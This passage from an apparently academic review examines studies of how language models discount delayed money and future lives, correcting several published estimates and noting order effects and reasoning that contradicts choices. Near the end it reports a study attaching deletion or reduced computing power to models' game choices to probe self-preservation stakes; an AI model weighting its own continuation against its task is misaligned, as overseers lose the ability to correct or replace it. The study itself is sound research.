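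For each delay of n months, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices and found M(n), the multiple of the immediate amount at which the model was indifferent between the two payments. The weight on money at that delay is 1/M(n). If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, M(12) is 2 and the weight is 0.5. They fitted an exponential and a hyperbola to these weights and compared the average errors.

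A hyperbola closely fitted the weights GPT-4o gave to delayed money, while an exponential fitted them poorly. Across several models, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential worse as scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose. Less noise in the larger models can't explain both trends, because it should have improved the fit of both curves. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models "place considerable weight on future value", since a hyperbola gives more weight to distant outcomes than an exponential does.

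That conclusion doesn't follow from the fit, because a hyperbola can be shallow or steep. Here are three possible choosers, with k per month for the hyperbolas:

| Discount function | Weight at 12 months | Weight at 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, k = 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Hyperbola, k = 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Exponential, 5% a year | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Both hyperbolas would fit perfectly in this experiment, yet one gives money in five years about sixteen times as much weight as the other. The exponential chooser gives it more weight than either. The relevant evidence for the claim is the curve's height at 60 months, but *Utility Engineering* argues from its shape.

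If anything, an exponential that fits clearly worse than a hyperbola over only five years suggests heavy discounting, because the two curves are hard to tell apart when discounting is slow. An exponential that matches the first hyperbola in the table at 0 and 60 months stays within about 0.02 of it in between. When an exponential is matched to the second hyperbola in the same way, the hyperbola is at 0.20 at ten months and the exponential is at 0.58.

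The hyperbolic shape could also come from simple interest. On a hyperbola, M(n) = 1 + kn, so the required payment grows by the same number of dollars each month, whereas an exponential corresponds to compound interest. A model that adds a flat $50 to $1,000 for each month of waiting will produce a perfect hyperbola, even if it has nothing resembling human impulsiveness.

Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers gave no consistent discount curve. That is reasonable for comparing curves, but it means the trend with scale applies only to models with a consistent curve. Six of nine models failed a similar requirement in the experiment by Ross and colleagues, so the omission could matter a good deal.

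The other limit is that every choice included $1,000 now. Suppose a model discounts any delayed payment by 30%, perhaps to account for the risk that the payment won't come, and by a constant 1% a month after that. Its weights would be 0.69 at one month, 0.62 at a year and 0.38 at five years. Neither curve fits these weights well, but the hyperbola comes closer. GPT-4o's close fit makes such a one-off penalty less likely for that model, but delaying both payments (a front-end delay) would have tested for it directly.

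### What seven models ask for $100

Erdem and Ashok asked seven models what payment in one year, and then in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and five from the GPT series, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini. They ran 100 trials per model at temperature 0.7 and compared each model's median answer with medians from a survey in 53 countries.

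They then solved for the two quasi-hyperbolic parameters. If X is the one-year answer and Y the ten-year answer,

100 = βδX and 100 = βδ^10 Y,

so δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX).

Erdem and Ashok report δ above 1 for o3-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and a model they label "GPT 4.0". A δ above 1 would mean that money becomes more valuable the longer it takes to arrive, and they see it as a sign that the models can't reason coherently about time. But their summary statistics contradict these δ values. δ can exceed 1 only if the one-year answer is higher than the ten-year answer, and the seven one-year answers run from $100 to $110, while the ten-year answers run from $150 to $310.

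| One-year answer | Ten-year answer | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 (models' highest) | $150 (models' lowest) | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| $105 (models' median) | $259 (models' median) | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| $100 (models' lowest) | $310 (models' highest) | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| $200 (median with countries included) | $1,000 (median with countries included) | 0.84 | 0.60 |

So δ lies between about 0.88 and 0.97 for every model. Calculating δ separately in each trial is unlikely to explain the reported values, because a model would have to demand more money for a one-year delay than for a ten-year delay in more than half of its trials.

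The reported β of 1.13 for Gemini matches the lowest one-year answer combined with the highest ten-year answer, which suggests that Gemini asked for nothing extra to wait one year and $210 extra to wait ten. This is the opposite of present bias. The medians show the same tendency, with a return of 5% for the first year and about 10% a year over the whole decade, though they may come from different models. A hyperbolic chooser's annual rate would fall over that period.

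The ten-year answers look like the results of a calculation, even though the models had been asked for their own preference and told that "no calculation is needed". Compounded annually, $100 grows to $259 in ten years at 10% and to $311 at 12%. The lowest answer, $150, is what $100 becomes at 5% simple interest. The median answer with the countries included was $1,000, which fits the human habit of multiplying $100 by the number of years.

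Erdem and Ashok's main finding holds up after the correction. These models asked for far less compensation than people did and had little or no present bias. But that does not guarantee that they would reject the landfill in the town council's case. Answers of $259 and $150 both show more patience than the typical country's answer, yet they lead to opposite decisions. At the discount rate implied by $259, a $20 million harm 50 years away is worth about $170,000 today, well short of the $2 million saving. At the rate implied by $150, it is worth about $2.6 million, which is enough to refuse the site.

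### The 2026 results

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the 27 Kirby items to two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and to a Gemini and a Claude model that their results table identifies only by model family. The models answered without a chain of thought.

| Respondent | k per day | Simple interest per year | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 91% | 89% |
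| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 58% | 93% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 58% | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 58% | 93% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 475% | 96% |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 913% | 94% |

The models' discount rates (k) are between an eighth and a fifth of the human controls'. Three of the scores are identical because 0.0016 is the geometric midpoint of one of the questionnaire's brackets, from 0.001 to 0.0025, so the underlying rates may still differ within that range.

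The models are impatient by financial standards. A model with a k of 0.0016 would turn down some offers that pay 36% a year, and that k is ten times the score of a model that simply compares each item with a market interest rate. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sums instead of using the printed ones, the estimates were much higher and more erratic, which is a reason not to treat 0.0016 as a fixed trait.

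They also gave 30 models an investment choice, which covers newer systems and longer delays. The sooner option paid $20,000 in six months, and the later one paid $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts, 32 for each later sum, gave no deadline for needing the money, so the choice depended on the model's default preference. At $100,000, a return of about 18% a year, GPT-5.4 chose the later payment in 20 of the 32 prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 26. At $300,000, or 33% a year, both always chose the later payment. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the choice depended largely on the order of the options, so their averages are weak evidence of patience.

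Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put a broader set of psychology questions to older and newer models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. On questions about preferences, which cover both risk and time, the larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus matched the majority of people on four of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku on three and Claude 2 on one. On questions about probability and forecasting, the more advanced models instead gave more accurate answers. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback partly explains the human-like preferences.

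A battery like this can include only one or two questions about time, and the usual choice is $100 today against $110 tomorrow, paired with the same payments a month later. This is a very insensitive test for a hyperbolic reversal. A hyperbolic chooser takes the $100 today only if

100 > 110/(1 + k), which means k > 0.1 per day.

At a 30-day delay, the chooser prefers the $110 at any value of k, so the reversal appears only when k is above 0.1, or 3,650% a year in simple interest. The average human control on the Kirby items (k = 0.013) would wait for the $110 both times and appear consistent, as would the average heroin patient in that study. For a model with k = 0.0016, tomorrow's $110 is worth $109.82 today, so it would answer the same way as a model that doesn't discount at all.

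An answer that looks rational on this item is therefore weak evidence against hyperbolic discounting. With $101 in place of the $110, the reversal would appear only for k between 0.01 and about 0.014, a range that just includes the average human control. A steeper discounter would take the $100 both times, and every model in the Kirby table would wait both times. A longer gap between the two payments is a better test for those models. A chooser with k = 0.0016 will take $100 today over $104 in 30 days, but will wait for the $104 if both payments are moved back a year.

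### The size of the payment and the wording

People discount large sums less steeply than small ones. There is little evidence on whether models do too, which matters because most advice concerns larger amounts than those in the Kirby items. Goli and Singh, Ross and colleagues, and Mazeika and colleagues all fixed one of the two payments at 1,000. In the investment choice, only the later payment changed, so GPT-5.4's shift towards waiting shows that it responds to a better return. Testing for a magnitude effect would require increasing both payments in the same proportion.

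*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did use three payment sizes, with later payments of about $25, $55 and $85. But for most of the models it covers, including several reasoning models, the fitted curves didn't consistently show willingness to wait rising with the premium and falling with the delay. A model whose choices don't follow this pattern has no discount rate to compare across payment sizes.

Erdem and Ashok's data hint that the type of question matters more than the sum. Besides the two $100 questions, they asked each model to choose between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month. The median answers, scored 0 or 1, average 0.7 across the seven models, so the models split five to two. At least two models therefore took the $3,400, whichever answer was scored as 1. Those models turned down a 12% return for waiting one month, although no model in the study had asked for more than 10% to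 wait a year. A magnitude effect would have made them more patient with the larger sum.

The way a choice is presented can also change a model's answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked their investment question in eight settings, such as a household decision or a committee's. Some models' preference for the long-term option shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed. Ross and colleagues found only a slight shift in GPT-4 Turbo's choices about whether to wait when they changed the order and labels of the options. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o ranks outcomes similarly across seven languages and several phrasings. This is consistent with the language differences that Goli and Singh found, since a model could rank outcomes identically in two languages and still be more patient in one.

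### Why the estimates moved

Some of the change comes from which people the models are compared with. These benchmarks differ so much that the same model could look impatient in one study and patient in another.

| Study | Sooner payment | Extra wait | Human benchmark | Models compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | 1,000 tokens in a month | 1 to 36 months | Published rates, all below 100% a year | Steeper |
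| Ross and colleagues | $0 to $1,000 now | 1 month to 50 years | A 1991 experiment | Steeper |
| Erdem and Ashok | $100 now | 1 and 10 years | 53 countries, typically about 100% for the first year | Flatter |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Less than $85 today | 7 to 186 days | Kirby controls, about 475% a year | Flatter |

A discount rate of 58% a year is an eighth of the Kirby controls' rate, but it is ordinary among the people in Goli and Singh's benchmark. The comparison is rough, because measured rates fall as delays grow and the Kirby delays are short. Even so, finding models less patient than people in 2023 and more patient than people in 2026 doesn't by itself show that models have changed.

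The human benchmark can't explain all of the differences between the studies. GPT-3.5's choices didn't depend on the amounts at all, which wouldn't look patient next to any human sample. GPT-4 discounted more steeply than the published human rates, while the models in Erdem and Ashok's study required 10% or less to wait a year. The models or the questions must also have differed.

It is plausible that the models themselves have changed, but the evidence is indirect. Further training made Llama 2 70B much more far-sighted, and developers have done much more of this training since 2023. Better models should also avoid the kind of failures that Ross and colleagues found, such as choosing $0 now over a payment later. However, Bini and colleagues found that newer models gave more human-like answers to preference questions, which is hard to reconcile with a general move away from human impatience.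 Their six questions mix risk with time, though, so the two findings may not conflict.

How a model is asked also affects the result. Ross and colleagues and Goli and Singh used the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that it discounted money more steeply than people do, while CogBench put GPT-4 close to the human average. The studies also gave the model different roles. Goli and Singh asked for a survey participant's choice, Erdem and Ashok for the model's own preference, and Mazeika and colleagues for the state of the world it would prefer. None of them asked what a user should do, so their estimates are a poor guide to the financial advice a model would give.

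Models may also have become better at recognising the question. The compound-interest figures in Erdem and Ashok's data suggest that some models treated a question about preference as a finance exercise. A conversation in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) suggests that a model may also recognise a known effect in its own choices. Over a series of questions, the model chose between a shrinking payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks, and it switched to the later payment once the earlier one fell to 16 cents. Asked why, it said that such a switch often reflects hyperbolic discounting, but it described the earlier payment as coming one week sooner, when the difference was three weeks. Because the model got the terms of its own choice wrong, its explanation is not good evidence of how it chose.

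Ross and colleagues reworded their prompts to make recall less likely but could not rule it out. Recognition probably doesn't explain the Kirby scores in any simple way, since a model that recognized the questionnaire and treated it as a finance problem would have accepted every later payment. The model could still have been imitating a sensible respondent, who waits only for the better offers.

One experiment could separate these explanations. An experimenter would give GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 the Kirby choices twice, once with the published amounts and once with new amounts that have the same values of k. If the models have become more patient, k should fall from each model to the next in both versions. If the models are recognizing the published choices, the fall should appear mainly with the published amounts. If the differences come from the instruments and benchmarks, k should stay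 about the same throughout.

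## Whether a model's choices form a stable preference

The values of k in the last section are meaningful only if the model's choices follow a single discount function. The Kirby scoring procedure can't show that they do, because it returns a value for any 27 answers, however erratic. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the question and see how the answers change. The model should be more likely to choose the later payment when the premium for waiting is larger and less likely when the wait is longer, and the order in which the two payments are listed should make no difference.

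### Raising the later payment

Rios-Sialer and colleagues held the sooner payment and the delay of each Kirby item fixed and searched for the later sum at which Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B switched choices, up to 20 times the sooner payment. In the default condition, the prompt described a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the results.

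If a single hyperbolic discount curve described Qwen3-4B's choices, every item would give the same k. When the model answered in one word, it had a switching point on 26 of the 27 items, but the implied values of k varied widely, with a median of 0.018 per day, a mean of 0.076 and a maximum of 0.657. At the median, a reward loses half its value in about eight weeks, and at the maximum, in a day and a half. The model's score on the printed questionnaire was 0.0025, at which a reward would take more than a year to lose half its value.

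When Qwen3-4B wrote a short chain of thought before choosing, only 10 items had a switching point. On the item where it had cited inflation as a reason to take $31 today over $85 in a week, it still took the $31 when the later payment reached $620. A hyperbolic chooser would do that only with a k above 2.7 per day, a rate at which a reward loses half its value in under nine hours. Whatever the later sum, the model gave almost the same reason on item after item, that money today provides immediate access. This resembles GPT-3.5's choices in Goli and Singh's experiment, which depended on the dates and not the amounts.

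The model's written reasoning sometimes contradicted its choice. The clearest cases come from prompts that told the model it was a heroin user in treatment. Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today, then chose $280 in 19 days. On another item, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, though it gave nearly identical reasoning for taking the money now both times. Because that reasoning gives no ground for switching, it is a poor guide to what determined the choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues count such one-dollar reversals as evidence against a coherent preference, but a reversal alone doesn't show incoherence, since any chooser without randomness must switch at some exact dollar amount.

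A missing switching point is also hard to interpret. Qwen3-8B had one on only 8 of the 27 items without a chain of thought and on 12 with it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat the missing ones as extreme impatience, which can't be right for all of them if the search and the questionnaire used the same prompt. Qwen3-8B's Kirby score of 0.0016, with 93% of answers consistent, means it accepted the printed later sum on at least 16 items. It was therefore willing to wait on at least 8 of the 19 items without a switching point, and it may have kept choosing to wait as the sum fell. Under the heroin persona, the same model chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, with the explanation that the delay might help with impulse control.

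### A deadline that settles the answer

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used a test in which patience shouldn't matter. They gave 30 models the investment choice from the last section, between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts gave a time horizon and told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit for it. Each model answered 960 prompts, which combined ten horizon conditions (one with no horizon), three later sums, eight settings, two label styles and both orders of the options.

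Under the deadline rule, a payment that arrives after the horizon provides no benefit within it. With a two-year horizon, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so it is the right choice at any discount rate, including zero. The other horizons are less informative.

| Horizon | Pays in time | Why the answer is or isn't a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 months | Neither option | There is no right answer |
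| 6 months | $20,000 | The model can match the horizon to a date in the prompt |
| 1, 2 or 5 years | $20,000 | The model has to compare the horizon with the payment dates |
| 10 years | Both | The model can match the horizon to a date in the prompt |
| 20 or 50 years | Both | The choice depends on preference |

The next table gives the share of prompts in which each of three models chose the later payment. The figure in brackets is the share of prompt pairs in which swapping the order of the options left the answer unchanged.

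| Horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% (6%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) |
| 2 years | 50% (0%) | 0% (100%) | 1% (98%) |
| 5 years | 53% (6%) | 0% (100%) | 3% (94%) |
| 10 years | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| 50 years | 100% (100%) | 97% (98%) | 82% (73%) |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 looks undecided at horizons between one and five years because it almost always chose whichever option came first. At two years, every answer changed with the order, and raising the later payment from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. The original Qwen3-4B, run without its reasoning mode, chose the later payment more often as the horizon grew, from 55% at one year to 92% at five, although the payment would have missed the deadline every time. It may have associated a long horizon with a long-term investment without comparing the dates.

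Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 passed. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models did so by applying a crude cutoff, choosing the short-term option for any horizon under ten years, rather than by reasoning about when the money would arrive. The data can't support that distinction, because the later payment arrives in exactly ten years and correct reasoning would also produce a sharp switch at that point.

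The choice of horizons leaves a related gap. One, two and five years are all closer to six months than to ten years, so a model that picks the payment date nearest the horizon would also get a perfect score. A horizon of eight years would expose that shortcut. Moving the later payment to year four would test for the other shortcut, because a model that accounts for the deadline should then switch its choice when the horizon reaches four years.

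GPT-5.4 was less consistent when the deadline no longer mattered. With a 50-year horizon, it chose the $20,000 in 18% of prompts, and its answer depended on the order in about a quarter of the pairs.

### How an order effect passes for mild patience

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later payment 62% of the time when the prompt gave no horizon. Splitting the answers by order does not show the moderate preference for waiting that this overall figure suggests.

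| Model | Chose later payment when listed second | Chose later payment when listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |

Haiku always chose the later payment when it was listed second, but did so in only 11 of 48 pairs (23%) when it was listed first. In the other 37 pairs, it chose whichever option was listed second. Haiku chose to wait in all 11 pairs where the order made no difference, so it may have a weak preference for waiting, but its overall 62% rate of choosing the later payment doesn't measure that preference.

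An experimenter who saw only the averages would conclude that Haiku and Sonnet were close to indifferent. The offers return between about 18% and 40% a year, so the experimenter would infer a discount rate in that range, even though the order determined most of the choices.

Changing the labels from a and b to x and y mattered less. Most models gave nearly the same answers at the six-month and ten-year horizons, though several model families were less stable between one and five years.

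### Choices that ignore the premium

A discount function also requires the right response to the terms. In *Sparks of Rationality*, the researchers varied the delay d and the premium for waiting r, where r = L/S − 1, and fitted the probability of choosing the later payment as

P(later) = 1/(1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r))).

This surface should fall as the delay grows (b₁ below 0) and rise with the premium (b₂ above 0). It suits hyperbolic discounting well because, when the sooner payment is available today, a hyperbolic chooser is indifferent along a straight line on the surface, r = kd, with k = −b₁/b₂.

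With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B required a smaller premium for a longer wait, the reverse of the expected pattern, as though k were negative. Most of the other models, from the Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families, also lacked the expected pattern. Qwen3-8B showed it with and without reasoning, but the premium it required differed between the two modes, so it had two discount schedules.

The Qwen3-4B result is surprising because the same model, also with reasoning on, came close to maximizing expected value when choosing between a sure sum and a gamble. Reasoning also made models more likely to satisfy standard axioms of rational choice, such as transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. A model can therefore make coherent choices about risk but not about time.

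Two of Qwen3-8B's responses show why such data can be hard to interpret. When the model was offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow, it calculated that waiting was better at any realistic interest rate, then answered that it was indifferent because the prompt gave no rate. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, it reasoned that an AI can't receive money and that it should therefore answer "indifferent", but then chose the $30. The choice was sensible but contradicted the reasoning, as some of Qwen3-4B's choices did in the boundary search.

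### Accepting or rejecting a job

The choices so far are between two payments with fixed dates. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) instead infers patience from a series of job offers, using John McCall's 1970 model of job search, a standard one in economics. The prompt gives the language model the role of an unemployed worker who receives one job offer a day, at a wage w. The worker can accept and earn that wage every day from then on, or reject the offer, collect a benefit b for the day and see a new offer tomorrow. The prompt also includes the average wage offer, the spread of offers and the daily chance of dying.

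Let δ be the weight on the next day's income relative to today's, including the chance of surviving to receive it. The worker should accept if

w/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δV,

where w/(1 − δ) is the value of earning w forever and V is the expected value of facing tomorrow's offer. Only the left side depends on today's offer, so there is a single reservation wage, above which the worker accepts everything and below which the worker rejects everything. Patient workers hold out for more. Suppose the benefit is $50 a day and offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $50 and $150. A worker with δ = 0.5 should accept any wage above about $77, while one with δ = 0.9 should wait for $113 and one with δ = 0.99 for $137. An experimenter who finds the reservation wage can work backwards to δ.

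Inferring δ from the answers works only if they fit the job-search model. A worker should never accept a wage below the benefit, since turning down every job would pay more at any discount rate. The answers should switch from rejection to acceptance at a single wage, and some δ between 0 and 1 should explain that wage. If that δ describes the language model, it should also stay the same when the benefit, the wages and the risk of death change.

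Cook and colleagues tested open-weight models, mostly with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. Nearly all of them sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit. Larger models generally made this mistake less often, but the two reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 did worse than the ordinary version. OLMo 2 rarely made it because it rarely accepted any offer, so its low error rate is little evidence of good judgment. Cook and colleagues could recover discount factors only by allowing for random errors in the answers. They conclude that the models' choices were harder to rationalize, and their preferences more fragile, in this task than in simple games about dividing money.

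A low δ from this task would not necessarily mean impatience. The basic prompt tells the worker to maximize lifetime income, which leaves the chance of dying as the only reason to discount. If that chance is 1% a day, the correct δ is 0.99. A model that accepts $80 in the example above has either ignored the instruction or underestimated what further searching is worth, and there is no way to tell which from its answers. Another problem is that many models recognized the puzzle as McCall's, so Cook and colleagues added versions about selling a good or a financial asset.

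### Waiting for the second marshmallow

Two benchmarks from September 2026 have the model, acting as an agent, make the same choice repeatedly. Both adapt the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 trials on eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Over 20 steps, the agent could claim a reward of 1 and stop, or wait until the end and receive 2. About 17% of the agents claimed early.

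Impatience can explain only some of those early claims. The larger reward gets closer with each step, so waiting becomes more attractive under any fixed discount function, even for a hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic chooser that restarts its discount curve at every step. An agent that knows when the wait ends and chooses to wait at step 1 should therefore still be waiting at step 15. But only about 6% of agents claimed at the first opportunity, so more than 60% of the early claims came from agents that had already chosen to wait.

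An average 0.7% chance of claiming at each remaining step would produce about as many later claims, without any dramatic change in the model's preference. A chance that small would be hard to notice in a single question, but it accumulates over a long task.

The agents' stated reasons followed the story in the prompt. Agents told they were children mostly cited impulse, while those told they were old mostly weighed costs and benefits. Agents cited fatigue or boredom for about a fifth of the claims near the end, although 20 short prompts would not tire a model. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that explanations with more reasoning words were more likely to argue both for waiting and for claiming. But the share that did so rose only from 0.4% to 1.9%, and words like "but" and "although", which tend to appear in any text that argues both sides, counted as reasoning words. This is therefore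 weak evidence that reasoning makes agents inconsistent.

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran a similar task 19,200 times on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. The model waited to the end in 75.9% of runs. Telling it that it was a child multiplied the odds of claiming in any given minute by 66, compared with telling it it was an adult. Requiring it to question itself before each choice raised the odds by 42%, although Manakina and colleagues had expected this to lower them. When they removed both the age and the attitude to sweets from the prompt, nearly every agent waited to the end.

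That last result supports a stable default. Most of the impatience came from the characters the prompts described, and a model that plays an impulsive child impulsively is following instructions. Answers that change with the persona are therefore weak evidence about whether the model's own choices are stable. The effect of forced self-questioning is more worrying, because the questioning was meant to help the same character stick to the same goal.

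### When to speak of a preference

The strongest evidence that a model can have preferences despite some instability in its choices concerns risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with stated average returns and levels of risk. The models almost always rejected an investment that was worse in both respects, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an investment to another position on the list could change its value to a model, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the ranking is fairly stable but the strength of preference is not, and that this instability affects choices only when the model is nearly indifferent.

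Sensitivity to the order of options is a serious limitation for measuring discounting, because researchers measure a discount rate at the point where the chooser is indifferent. Suppose a model values $100 now and $110 in a month equally, but listing an option first adds 5% to its value. The model will switch to waiting at about $105 if the later payment is listed first and at about $116 if it is listed second. The measured rate is then 5% a month in one order and 16% in the other, even though the model would choose $200 in a month over $100 now in either order.

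It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people fail. About 95% of people's answers to the Kirby items fitted a single k, only slightly more than the 89% to 93% for the models under the default persona. Rios-Sialer and colleagues contrast the human figure with the models' scattered switching points, but the people in that study never faced the boundary search. Fewer than half of Halevy's students kept to their earlier choices after four weeks, and economists still speak of their time preferences. Most of the models with the worst results here are also small. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 handled the deadline almost perfectly, and without one, each gave the same answer in both orders for 92% of pairs.

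Researchers also disagree about what "preference" should mean. Cook and colleagues say that language models don't want anything, and use "preferences" to summarize how models respond to incentives. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked instead for signs that a model has a stake in what happens to it. They offered GPT, Claude and Gemini models points in a game and attached consequences such as deletion, reduced computing power or free time. The choices showed what they call meaningful coherence in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and consequence.

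However, 26 of the other combinations showed no detectable trade-off, which doesn't always mean the choices were incoherent. A model that takes the points regardless of the threat is consistent. It may give deletion no weight, or may not treat the prompt as true. Likewise, a model that always waits can have a preference even though its choices never show a switching point.

If a preference is a pattern of choice that predicts further choices, the evidence needed depends on how strong the claim is. Before saying that a model prefers one dated payment to another, it seems reasonable to require that the model give the same answer in at least nine out of ten pairs when the order or labels change. Improving an option should also never make the model less likely to choose it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 passed the order test in the investment choice without a deadline, and both chose the later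 payment at least as often when it was larger.

To have a discount rate attributed to it, a model should also switch between options at some point on nearly every item whose terms range from below its rate to above it, and the same k should predict its new choices about as well as it does for people. GPT-4o's close fit to a hyperbola is promising, but it comes from one type of question with the sooner payment fixed at $1,000. The effect of the order of the options must also be small compared with the precision the decision requires. In the landfill case, the break-even rate is 4.7%, so a model whose annual rate is 4% in one order and 6% in the other would give advice that depends on which option the councillor mentioned first. Always choosing $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months shows only that a model's rate is below about 18%, which doesn't settle the landfill decision either.

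The discount rate can be called a trait of the model only if it recurs with other sums, delays and settings. Testing one kind of question isn't enough, as results from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 show. Without a deadline, it chose the later payment 96% of the time, and its choices were as stable as Claude Opus 4.7's when the order of the options was swapped. With a two-year deadline, the order determined every answer.

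## Future lives and harms in place of money

Even a perfectly stable discount rate for money would be of little use to the council in evaluating the landfill if the leak caused deaths rather than financial losses. At 5% interest, an investor can turn $100 into about $1,150 in 50 years, but a life saved today can't be invested to produce eleven saved lives later.

The contrast is less sharp when people protect themselves. *Valuing Future Risks to Life* (Cropper and Sussman, 1990) uses the standard economic model of lifetime saving, which implies that people discount future risks to their own lives at the interest rate. Suppose a 40-year-old would pay $1,000 at age 60 for cleaner air that year. At 5% interest, $377 saved today will grow to $1,000 by then, so they should pay no more than $377 today for the same protection. They may still care just as much about being alive at 60. But this reasoning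 applies only when the same person holds the money and faces the risk, and most of the people who will drink the town's water in 50 years have no savings yet.

Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, draws two distinctions that discussions of discounting often blur. The first is between pure time preference and discounting an outcome because it will do less good later. For example, lining the landfill would do less good if hospitals could cure the illness by year 50. The second is between one's own future and other people's. Someone who saves nothing for retirement may still think that a stranger's death in 50 years is as bad as one today. For both reasons, a k from the Kirby items, which concern small sums for oneself, is weak evidence of how a model discounts future lives.

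### How people trade lives now against lives later

Cropper, Aydede and Portney, in *Discounting Human Lives*, observe that regulatory agencies are often reluctant to put dollar values on the benefits of safety programmes. An agency that instead counts lives saved must decide whether to give a life saved decades from now the same weight as one saved this year.

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports a survey of 3,000 households about hypothetical programmes. The median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six people in 25 years or 45 in 100 years. Those answers imply discount rates of 7.4% and 3.9% a year, so the rate falls as the delay grows, as it does for money.

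Neither of the simplest curves fits both answers. An exponential that passes through six people at 25 years gives 1,296 people at 100 years, and a hyperbola through the same point gives only 21. A quasi-hyperbolic curve can match both answers because it has two parameters, here a β of about 0.33 and a discount rate of about 2.7% a year. Most of the early discounting is therefore a single deduction of two-thirds for any rescue that isn't immediate. People might deduct this much because they doubt that a government will deliver a programme it promises for later. On that curve, one death today is equivalent to about 12 deaths in year 50. If the median respondent treats causing deaths like failing to prevent them, a landfill that kills ten people in year 50 is slightly less bad than one that kills one person this year.

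Cropper and colleagues also found that respondents placed less value on saving older people, though not in proportion to those people's remaining years of life. If a question leaves out ages, the answers may therefore depend on how old respondents imagine the people to be at each date.

The figure of 45 lives to one depends heavily on how the question was asked. In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, Frederick (2003) gave 401 people different versions of a survey about present and future lives. The implied preferences varied widely, and many versions showed no preference for current generations. He argues that some questions bring considerations such as uncertainty to mind while others suppress them. These results undermine the claim that the public heavily discounts future lives, but they don't establish that people are impartial. People asked outright whether future people matter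 less may say no because it sounds fair, and people choosing between programmes may doubt that the later one will work.

Psychologists have also measured concern for future generations without asking anyone to trade lives. Across eight studies with 6,866 participants, about 20% of people expressed high concern that was equally strong for near and distant generations. Some of the other 80% may have had little concern for any future generation, so they can't all be counted as discounters.

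In one of these studies, 903 people rated their agreement with seven statements about protecting people 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 years from now. The researchers compared only the ratings for the first date each person saw and found practically no difference between 100 years and 10,000. But most scores were near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference, and participants gave up nothing by agreeing. A person can agree strongly that distant generations deserve protection and still choose to save one person today over 45 people in a century.

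### Models' answers about future people

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 (the April 2025 version) and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a chief moral priority today. Each of the 16 open questions named both sides of a dispute, such as whether future people matter morally as much as people alive now or whether present people deserve overwhelming priority. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and used GPT-4.1 to classify the view in each answer. GPT-4.1 favoured the future-focused side in 25.2% of its answers and Kimi-K2.6 in 23.3%. Many of GPT-4.1's other answers were mixed rather than present-focused.

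The models also chose between the fictional charities in each of 24 pairs, such as a future-focused one that monitors new pathogens and one that distributes malaria bednets. On average, GPT-4.1 recommended the future-focused charity with a probability of 16.3%, and Kimi-K2.6 with a probability of 13.1%.

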